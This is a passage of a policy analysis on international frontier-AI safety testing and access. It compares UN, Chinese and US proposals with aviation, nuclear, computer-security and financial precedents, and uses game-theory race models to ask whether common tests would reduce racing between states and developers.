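They word their position on access carefully, calling for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. A neutral rule would meet that condition because it would leave the gap unchanged. They are more ambitious about testing, and want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. A government with its own testers could judge a foreign model without relying on the developer or the US government, even if it had no say over who could use the model.

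### The United Nations process

The UN has the widest membership but the least power over models. All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who discussed the meeting afterwards saw it as a real opportunity for poorer countries, though some found it abstract. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

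The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance does not write or run tests. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the Dialogue produce two common frameworks, one for evaluating frontier models and one for capacity and access. If states adopted such a plan, the UN would become the only place where countries without a frontier developer had an equal say in defining the tests.

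A separate scientific panel of 40 members supplies the evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the panel's work. The panel is therefore a plausible source of shared facts for a testing agreement, but not of the standard that models must meet to pass.

Participants in the UN consultations also differed over what access should include. Governments ranked building up their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel took a similar view of the problem, concluding that countries fall behind because they cannot influence how AI develops, and that using the finished product does not solve this. It found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent,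 which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

### China's organisation and open weights

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the 2026 conference, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a partnership that will help countries develop their own abilities, rather than an exclusive club.

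Tanner and colleagues summarise a sceptical discussion among experts, who noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. Some thought the organisation was mainly for show and offered no clear commitments. It has no published role in testing comparable to the one Hassabis or Amodei would give an American body. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a separate initiative from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that in July invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and evaluation tools.

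According to the same discussion, open-weight models have so far helped other countries more than Chinese diplomacy has. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, defends releasing such models on grounds of both safety and fairness. He believes security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, TechCentral reports. Defenders everywhere can study and use an open model, but attackers can too.

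A free download also doesn't mean that everyone can use the model. DeepSeek-V3, by now an old model, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a user needs at least five of them to load the model. A ministry or a university can buy or rent these chips, but a village clinic would have to rely on somebody else's service, and the provider could cut the clinic off.

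China's openness could also shrink. The experts saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure, and no treaty requires companies to publish the weights of their next models.

### Three meanings of "access for all"

Kazakhstan is a useful test case because its president signed the Call for Control and, in June, its government joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. A hospital there might want to use an American model that has passed every test.

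Altman's forum would give access to every country that takes part and follows the rules. A hospital in Kazakhstan could get the model if Kazakhstan met those conditions, the developer agreed to sell and Washington did not object. Amodei's coalition would give access to all allies. Few observers consider Kazakhstan a democracy, so it would probably have to wait and accept limits on surveillance before sharing in the benefits. Joining Pax Silica has not settled the question of access, since many of its members are still seeking reassurance that they will be able to keep using American models.

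When a model's weights are open, anyone who can download them has access. The hospital would need hardware and skilled staff but nobody's permission. Its model would be some months behind the best, and the hospital would have no assurance that any government had tested the model before release.

Open-weight models also limit how much pressure the other two arrangements can exert. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as UK AISI found in July, a country that refuses to join a forum has to use models that far behind and do without the convenience of a managed service. That may be a serious loss for a bank under attack, but a fairly small one for a government that wants a competent assistant for its tax office. A forum that relies on exclusion to enforce its rules therefore needs its members' models to stay well ahead of open-weight ones.

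| Proposal | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Whom it binds | Who may join | What passing earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum (July 2026) | The forum | Not settled | Members, through the threat of losing access | States and companies that follow the rules | Access for those who comply, if the developer and Washington agree |
| OpenAI's standards paper (September 2026) | AI safety institutes and industry bodies, through CAISI | National bodies | Nobody, unless a state adopts the standards | States that work with the United States | No right to release or access |
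| Hassabis's body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and National Labs | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the United States | Any developer whose model meets the benchmarks | Entry to the American market |
| Amodei's agency and coalition | Government sets standards for evaluators | A public agency or authorised private evaluators | Large developers under US law | Democracies first, then states that meet the coalition's standards | Release in the United States; coalition members share benefits under separate rules |
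| Call for Control | Governments coordinate standards; a new institution might set them | Independent evaluators | Nobody | Any country whose leader endorses it | Nothing specified |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody | All 193 member states | Nothing specified |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No announced role | No announced role | No announced testing duties | States that sign the agreement | Nothing; open weights are available without a pass |

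## What do agreements on aviation, nuclear power and computer security show?

Most proposals for shared AI testing borrow from an older arrangement. Amodei took the US aviation authority as his model and Hassabis the private body that polices American brokers, while other writers look to international treaties. Aviation came closest to broad access on neutral terms, because states must accept one another's safety certificates if they meet a common minimum standard. The nuclear treaty spread reactors widely but let five states keep nuclear weapons. Members of the computer security agreement accept one another's certificates only for fairly light tests.

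States almost never begin by negotiating a complete system for a new technology, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished in July. The article cites civil aviation and nuclear safety as systems that grew out of narrow, practical steps. Nuclear inspection did begin narrowly, with research reactors and small power plants, but aviation fits the description less well. The states that met in Chicago in 1944 agreed on certificates, mutual recognition and a permanent organisation in a single treaty, and adopted detailed airworthiness standards in 1949.

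### Aviation: recognition above a common minimum

Article 31 of the Chicago treaty, reprinted by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), requires every aircraft on an international flight to have a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it. Under Article 33, other members must accept the certificate if that state's requirements are at least as strict as the common minimum, which is why a Kenyan airliner can land in Paris on a Kenyan certificate. ICAO, a UN agency, sets the minimum but does not certify aircraft.

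ICAO describes its airworthiness standards as the minimum basis for recognising certificates when foreign aircraft fly into or over a country. This duty to recognise certificates does not extend to registration, so a country normally approves a foreign design before putting aircraft of that design on its own register, a step called validation. Its regulator relies on much of the work done in the manufacturer's home country, but can ask for more.

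Airlines from small countries benefited greatly because they could fly abroad without a separate inspection in every state on the route. Boeing and Airbus also benefited because most of the world trusted the regulators that certified their aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much depends on that trust. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Canada essentially rubber-stamped the decision, according to John Gradek, an aviation specialist at McGill University quoted in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026). One MAX crashed near Jakarta in October 2018 and another near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a program called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down, and many pilots did not know the program existed.

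AIN's *EASA Suspends Boeing 737 Max Operations In and To Europe* (2019) reports that China and several other states had grounded the MAX before Europe did. On 12 March EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including commercial flights by foreign airlines. The FAA followed a day later. None of these governments had to leave the Chicago treaty or wait for ICAO's permission.

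EASA then refused to rely on the FAA's judgment that the aircraft was fit to return. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) lists EASA's four conditions: its own approval of every design change, a wider review of safety-critical systems that an EU-US agreement had left to the FAA, a complete explanation of both accidents, and adequate crew training. Patrick Ky, EASA's director, admitted that the wider review was "not very popular with our American colleagues".

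About 20 EASA experts spent roughly 20 months on the review. EASA (2020) required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA and broadly the same training. The two differences were that EASA let crews silence a false stall warning and temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. EASA's study of the wiring had also led to one of the design changes that both authorities required, so its review probably improved the aircraft for American passengers too.

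The FAA also asked NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft but that the rule was inadequate. Boeing had to reassess only the parts that a change affected, so nobody had to examine how all the changes worked together. Some of the requirements applied to the MAX dated from 1967. An AI agreement would need a better rule for updates, because a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools a month after it passes testing.

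The right to recheck another state's certification would work for AI too. A state that doubted one model's certificate could suspend that model and run its own tests while still accepting the others. Aviation's slow pace would not suit AI, however. Airlines still wanted the 737 MAX after it had been grounded for 20 months. If a frontier model were suspended for that long, open-weight models would have overtaken it more than a year before it returned, assuming the lag UK AISI measured on cyber tasks.

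### When certificates become a trade weapon

Canada became stricter after the MAX crashes. The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 business jet in 2018 and the G600 a year later, but Canada delayed certifying them because it was concerned that fuel could freeze in extreme cold. Gradek told The Canadian Press that the FAA had used an exemption to let Gulfstream deal with icing later. In January 2026 President Trump announced that he was decertifying Canadian-made aircraft and threatened a 50 per cent tariff on them. Canada approved four Gulfstream models the following month.

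Canada's transport minister denied that political pressure had influenced the decision. The timing does not prove that it did, but it will make the next Canadian approval of an American jet harder to trust. Maruf and Isidore (2026), in *Trump says he's decertifying Canada-made aircraft and threatens 50% tariffs*, quote the aviation consultant Richard Aboulafia, who said that no president had ever decertified jets directly and called using safety as a tool in a trade war "an incredibly bad idea". Governments would be at least as tempted to use AI certificates this way, because fewer people could tell whether a technical objection was genuine.

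China's C919 airliner shows how a late entrant depends on established regulators. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 EASA's pilots had nearly finished their flight tests and had found no major hardware risks, but sources could not say when approval would come. The delay also costs the manufacturer, Comac, sales outside Europe. *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive of Malaysia's main airline group said Western certification would improve the aircraft's chances. The Chicago treaty gives European and American regulators no special authority over Malaysia, but they have it in practice because buyers trust them.

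China also has leverage. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) relays a claim that Airbus deliveries to China have been delayed because Europe has been slow to approve the C919.

A safety certificate doesn't guarantee supply either. Comac's C919 flies on Leap-1C engines, which GE helps to build. The US government suspended GE's licences to ship engines to Comac in late May 2025, and Reuters' *US Lifts License Suspensions for GE Jet Engines to China's COMAC* (2025) reports that it lifted the suspension in early July. GE confirmed that deliveries had resumed, according to Bruno's *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*. The dispute concerned trade and technology, and nobody had found the engines unsafe. Anthropic's foreign customers were in much the same position a year later.

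### Nuclear power: technology in exchange for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear power and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article III forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is subject to IAEA checks.

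IAEA inspectors compare a state's records with the nuclear material they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor that material between visits. They can do this because the material can be measured. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it knows what size of discrepancy would be serious.

For a long time, nuclear inspectors mostly saw what governments declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites, and the IAEA uncovered the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement from 1997, gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each state decides whether to accept it.

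Japan and South Korea built large nuclear industries under this system. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons, which they still have, and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers nevertheless exempted India from their usual export conditions, so it obtained much of the trade that other countries had earned by giving up the bomb.

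### Belfield's agency and his treaty on chips

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, adapts this bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to frontier AI. It would begin with the national institutes' tests and the agreements reached at AI summits. Later it might check data centres remotely and eventually send inspectors.

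The agency's power would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot simply stockpile them and leave. Many steps in chip production also depend on one to three companies, whereas the controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Members would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners, starting with reports from just six companies. They would then add random audits and, later, security features built into the chips.

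He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Allies would get a share in the leading project, and countries outside the partnership would be further behind.

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that states do not agree on how dangerous AI is, and that software is harder to control than uranium. Belfield replies that tests will produce evidence of the danger, and that training needs large, visible data centres even if the finished model is a file. He concedes that his chip treaty could encourage smuggling and, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would divide states into those that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He thinks China would probably stay out. That is a serious weakness, because the nuclear treaty includes all five states whose weapons it recognises.

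His reply about data centres also assumes that training will keep needing more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need. This seems to have begun, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained below California's threshold. Chips still matter for research and for serving millions of users, but inspectors who looked only for the largest training runs would have missed many of those models.

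The exchange of supply for inspection could also work for AI, at least for chips, which inspectors can count. Inspectors cannot track models this way. DeepSeek-V3's parameters fit on an ordinary hard disk, and copying them leaves the original intact. A state with a nuclear reactor eventually needs more fuel, but one that has downloaded a strong open-weight model can leave the agreement and keep using it.

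### Computer security: a ceiling on trust

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. They define seven levels of assurance, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means that testers examined the product more closely, but by itself it is only weak evidence that the product is more secure. At EAL 2, testers work mainly from design documents and their own tests, and from EAL 4 they also examine source code.

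Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates up to a limit. Since 2014 the general limit has been EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. Before that it was EAL 4. Members also accept certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, for which governments, companies and laboratories jointly write detailed requirements for one type of product.

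Members lowered the ceiling partly because they wanted comparable results. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* calls for reproducible testing that raises the general level of security without badly affecting the price of products or delaying them. Results are easier to reproduce when every laboratory works through the same list. An expert who spends months searching source code may find flaws that nobody else would, but another government cannot easily check the work.

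The arrangement lets a member reject a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the member's law, or if the member wants to use the product to protect classified information. Governments therefore recognise each other's tests for ordinary office equipment but rely on their own tests for products that handle secrets.

Technology companies gained most from the Common Criteria arrangement, because one certificate helps them sell in many countries. States without testing laboratories also benefit. Jordan and Belgium joined in December 2024 as members that accept certificates but issue none, which brought the total to 33 members, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. China is not a member. A certificate does not give buyers a right to the product.

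AI safety institutes could copy this ceiling on mutual recognition. They might first accept each other's black-box cyber tests, while each continues to run its own tests that need a model's parameters or classified knowledge of weapons. But these deeper tests are the most likely to find a hidden danger, so recognition would be broadest for the tests that are least informative to governments.

An AI certificate would need to expire much sooner than a Common Criteria certificate for computer security, which normally lasts five years and applies to a fixed version of a product. New attacks can make a Common Criteria certificate outdated sooner, but they do not give a product such as a firewall new functions. A model's measured abilities, however, can grow when someone finds a better way to phrase a request, even if its developer has changed nothing. An AI certificate would therefore also need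 to require retesting when a new technique appears.

### Export lists and financial standards

Forty-two states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its members include Russia but not China. They agree on common lists and tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but each government decides on its own licences, so one may approve a sale that another has turned down. The arrangement gives exporters some predictability but does not entitle buyers to anything. It would not have helped Britain or France in June 2026, because it does not stop one member from refusing exports to another.

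A common control list could also work for AI. If allies agreed which abilities made a model subject to control, a developer could check its model against the list before launch. The process members use to revise their lists is less suitable. They normally revise them once a year and by consensus, so an ability might reach open-weight models before the members had finished defining it. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members have introduced new controls outside the arrangement because they could not reach agreement within it.

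The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. Its standards have no legal force, but members promise to put them into national law and review one another's progress. Large international banks gained more consistent rules, while countries outside the board had to deal with standards they had not written.

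Every year the Financial Stability Board names about thirty banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators make them hold extra capital. An AI forum could publish a similar list of developers that need stricter testing, and update it as companies grow or decline. It would have trouble matching the measurement behind the banking rules, because AI testers have no figure for danger comparable to a bank's capital ratio, which regulators can calculate from its accounts.

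### Which precedent came nearest?

| Agreement | Members | United States and China both in it? | Who decides in a particular case | What membership offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago treaty on aviation | 193 states | Yes | National aviation authorities | Recognition of aircraft certificates that meet the minimum |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 states | Yes | Supplier states, after IAEA checks | Peaceful nuclear technology |
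| Common Criteria arrangement | 33 participants | No | National certification bodies | Recognition of certificates up to a set level |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | No | Each exporting state | Shared lists and information |
| Financial Stability Board | 24 countries and territories, and the EU | Yes | National regulators | A say in common standards |

Aviation is the best precedent for broad access on neutral terms. Under Article 33, recognition of a certificate depends on how strict its requirements are, regardless of whether the state that issued it is rich, democratic or allied with anyone. The aviation agreement also left states' relative positions roughly as they were, since countries that built airliners kept building them and the others could fly them abroad. The Common Criteria arrangement is similarly neutral in form, but it has far fewer members and recognises a narrower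 range of certificates. The nuclear treaty has almost as many members as the aviation one, but its terms openly treat states unequally.

The aviation treaty and the Common Criteria arrangement set rules for when an importing state should accept a foreign certificate. They don't cover the problem Anthropic's customers had in June 2026, when their governments were willing to accept Fable 5 but the exporting state would not allow its export. Of the five agreements, only the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a promise to supply, and it leaves suppliers free to choose their customers. An AI agreement that copied Article 33 word for word would still need a rule on when the developer's home government may cut off other members' access.

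## Would common tests reduce the incentive for states to race?

Common tests would give states less reason to skip safety testing, particularly states that depend on foreign models. The tests would do much less to slow development. A government can put every model through the agreed test and still press its companies to build the next one as fast as possible. Publishing the results could slow a race or speed it up, depending on what they reveal and how close the rivals are.

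### A testing game

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a new model and must decide whether to test it before release. The numbers here are illustrative. Each state gets 10 if both test. If only one tests, the state that skips the test gains 3, because it releases earlier and saves money, and the other loses 3. Untested models are also more dangerous, so each state that skips the test causes an expected harm of h to both states.

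If only A skips testing, A gets 13 − h and B gets 7 − h. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage, but each suffers the harm from two untested models and gets 10 − 2h. The table shows the payoffs when h is 2, with A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| A skips | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

State A does better by skipping safety tests whether or not state B tests. Its payoff is 11 instead of 10 if B tests, and 6 instead of 5 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and each gets 6, although each would have got 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

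Whether or not B tests, A does better by skipping its own test when h is below 3. If B tests, A gets 13 − h by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A gets 10 − 2h by skipping and 7 − h by testing. A skips too readily because it ignores the harm to B. The 3 that A gains by skipping comes from B, so a skipped test leaves the two states 2h worse off in total. When h is above 3, each state tests out of self-interest and needs no agreement.

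Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar threshold for a bigger decision. A leading state and a lagging one each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field). Racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, each pauses out of self-interest. Below that threshold, states that are nearly equal tend to race. The lagging state may also race while the leader pauses, because it sees a small chance to overtake.

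*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes, more bleakly, that rival states will cut safety work to the bare minimum. But its formula for a state's security includes only the state's own capability and its rival's, which is equivalent to setting h to zero in the testing game.

### What losing access would change

Now suppose a state that skips the test loses access to other states' models, and that this access is worth p. If A skips alone, it gets 13 − h − p, so testing is the better choice once p exceeds 3 − h. The condition is the same if B skips. If h is 2, p has to be only slightly more than 1. If other states would notice a skipped test only half the time, p has to be twice as large.

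Altman's forum relies on this kind of pressure because it would offer models only to those who follow the rules. The threat of losing access would work on a state whose banks and hospitals run on foreign models, but it would have little effect on a state with its own frontier models. For China, which already does without OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, p is close to zero, and open-weight models reduce p for every state.

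A threat that works on only one state can leave that state worse off. Suppose h is 2, B would lose access worth 4, and A would lose nothing. B tests and A skips, so A gets 11 and B gets 5. Without the threat, both would have skipped and each got 6. The danger is lower with the threat because only one untested model is in use, but B ends up with 1 less, and A gets more than it would if both tested.

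To influence a state that has its own frontier model, other states would have to withhold something else it wants. American developers want foreign customers, so importing states could refuse untested models, and the European Commission can already order a model withdrawn from the EU market. Belfield's treaty would withhold chips, which matter more to China than American chatbots do.

A leading state can also reward a lagging one for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each state prefers keeping it to breaking it. When the benefits of leading are high, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

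### What a 30-day test does to a six-month lead

Governments also worry about delay. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January, the follower finishes an equally capable one on 1 July, and a test takes 30 days.

| Who tests | Leader releases | Follower releases | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 January | 1 July | Six months |
| Leader only | 31 January | 1 July | Five months |
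| Both | 31 January | 31 July | Six months |

A common test is therefore neutral in release time, not equalising, and it spares the leader the month it would lose by testing alone.

The test also does not restrict use inside the laboratory. The leader's engineers can start using the model on 1 January, while the testers are still examining it, but the follower's engineers have to wait until July. If the model helps to build its successor, that six-month lead may matter more than the release date.

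Testing alone poses little threat to a leader with a six-month advantage, because it delays the leader's release by a month while research continues. Even if the leader stopped research completely, it might not lose its lead quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as it catches up. The six-month and 12-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not measure any real country's lead.

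The fear of falling behind during testing is better founded when rivals are close. If the leader were only 20 days ahead, a 30-day test would put it ten days behind a rival that skipped it. Companies already plan for rivals with weaker safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. A common test would remove that justification if it also bound the other developer.

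### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution makes winning less likely. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

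A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

How much risk the teams take depends on what they know. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Strong enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Weaker enmity, skill counts for less (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
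|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Their own capability only | 33 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent | 42 per cent |

The risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether reducing safety would help. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level, s, equal to its lead divided by e, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risk. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can choose complete safety.

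Openness can help when enmity is weaker and skill matters less, as in the last column. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength takes risks in case the rival is stronger, but may find those risks unnecessary once it knows.

A common pass mark would set a minimum for the safety level, s. If both teams had to reach 0.9, the risk of disaster would be at most 10 per cent, and if neither went above 0.9, the more capable team would still win. Such a rule would be neutral and very valuable, but it requires a test that can measure s, which AI safety institutes do not yet have.

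Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. In their model of two states, a number m sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20.

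Races generally become more dangerous as m rises, because cutting corners is then more likely to win the race. Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when m is low and more dangerous when m is high. In the paper's simulation, the effect reverses at m = 6.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Believing it was far behind, the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, and it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that build-up.

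The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, increased the American incentive to race, the opposite of what openness is supposed to do. It showed the Americans that the Soviet programme was further along than they had thought. President Eisenhower gave the lagging American programme priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

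Frontier AI development has some of the features of a race that would get worse if competitors' positions were made public. The leading developers are close in capability, and many of their executives expect self-improving AI to turn a small lead into a large one. If governments share that belief, even mistakenly, publishing a table that shows two countries a few weeks apart could do more harm than good.

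### When publishing test results would help

Evidence of danger usually reduces the incentive to race because it raises governments' estimates of h. If two governments believe that h is 1 and a joint test convinces them that it is 4, both will start testing without a treaty. Precise evidence also helps. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to invest together to avoid crossing a catastrophic climate threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it. A joint finding would probably also be more convincing than one government's warning, which a rival could dismiss as an attempt to slow its progress.

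Reassuring test results increase the incentive to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the best AI model gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist, and at high risk, restraint can persist but all-out racing cannot. Racing after a reassuring result would be reasonable if the result were correct, but a test cannot rule out danger.

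Test results for unreleased models matter most, because rivals cannot test those models themselves. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's economic model where capabilities stay hidden until release, a company can break an understanding to go slowly and build a lead before anyone notices. If safety knowledge advances at half of full development speed and release comes six months after development, the company gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Shorter delays make restraint easier to sustain, so they suggest having outside evaluators work within companies and report on progress before release.

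This advice seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that openness often raises the risk. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to take less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other over time and can respond to a breach by speeding up. Disclosure is therefore safer as part of an agreement than without one.

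Even then, more openness can make early stopping harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop development for good but are unsure whether their rival is rational enough to do the same. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing can continue until disaster. Faster news tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first, and at moderate levels of trust this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Early stopping becomes stable again only when news travels faster still.

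States that agree on common tests should publish the dangers the tests find and confirm which models have been tested. They could keep exact capability scores for unreleased models confidential, and share them with each other only when each side has made a commitment that the scores help verify. Keeping scores secret for released models would achieve little, since anyone can measure what those models can do.

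### Tests that leave speed alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies within one country, but its results are also relevant to states. Three companies each devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety and choose how much to devote to research into stronger models. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One company will win a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a company's chances. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

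The main inputs again come from the AI Futures Project, which assumes that a full-speed race would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Gan then compares several forms of restraint.

| What the companies do | Computing power spent on research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50 per cent | 75 per cent |
| One slows to the common pace by itself | 0.06 per cent at that company, 35 per cent at the others | 57 per cent |
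| All race but raise safety spending to 25 per cent | 75 per cent | 54 per cent |
| All follow the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7 per cent | 47 per cent |
| All follow the best common rule with no time limit | 0.06 per cent | 6 per cent |

With no time limit, the common rule extends the period to 69 months. The companies race because each counts only a third of the danger its research adds, while a head start improves its chance of winning the prize. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much risk as the companies would require if they decided together.

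One company's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would. This supports common rules in general more than it supports common safety tests, because a test resembles extra safety spending more than a limit on speed. When the companies in Gan's model spend more on safety, they also race harder, which cancels part of the benefit. Gan expects the same of the Joint Commitment, whose audits could lower the risk but would not slow development.

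Publishing methods would have a much larger effect than publishing scores. If every company released its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Spending 0.06 per cent of computing power on research is close to a halt, which no company has offered. If racing carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent, a difference of 21 percentage points instead of 69, which is still large enough to matter.

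### What the models leave out

These models offer some evidence about whether two rivals will cut corners on safety. None of them includes a country that uses AI without developing it, so they can't show whether a hospital in such a country would get the AI system that passes the tests.

These models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. In practice, a government can sign an agreement on tests while its companies decide how fast to develop, and the companies may care more about a domestic competitor than a foreign one. American developers face both kinds of competition, but Gan's model includes several companies and no foreign rivals, while the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues includes two states and no companies.

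In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, the race ends when one side wins. Frontier developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next. This should make a small lead less decisive, unless self-improving AI produces a final winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model holds constant what each state knows and how decisive the race is, although real states spy, bluff and change their minds.

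A bank may pay more for an AI system that has passed a respected safety test, and some governments may refuse to buy one that hasn't. Most of the formal models treat safety only as a cost. In the testing game, a certificate that brought in sales worth more than 3 − h would make testing worthwhile without any threat.

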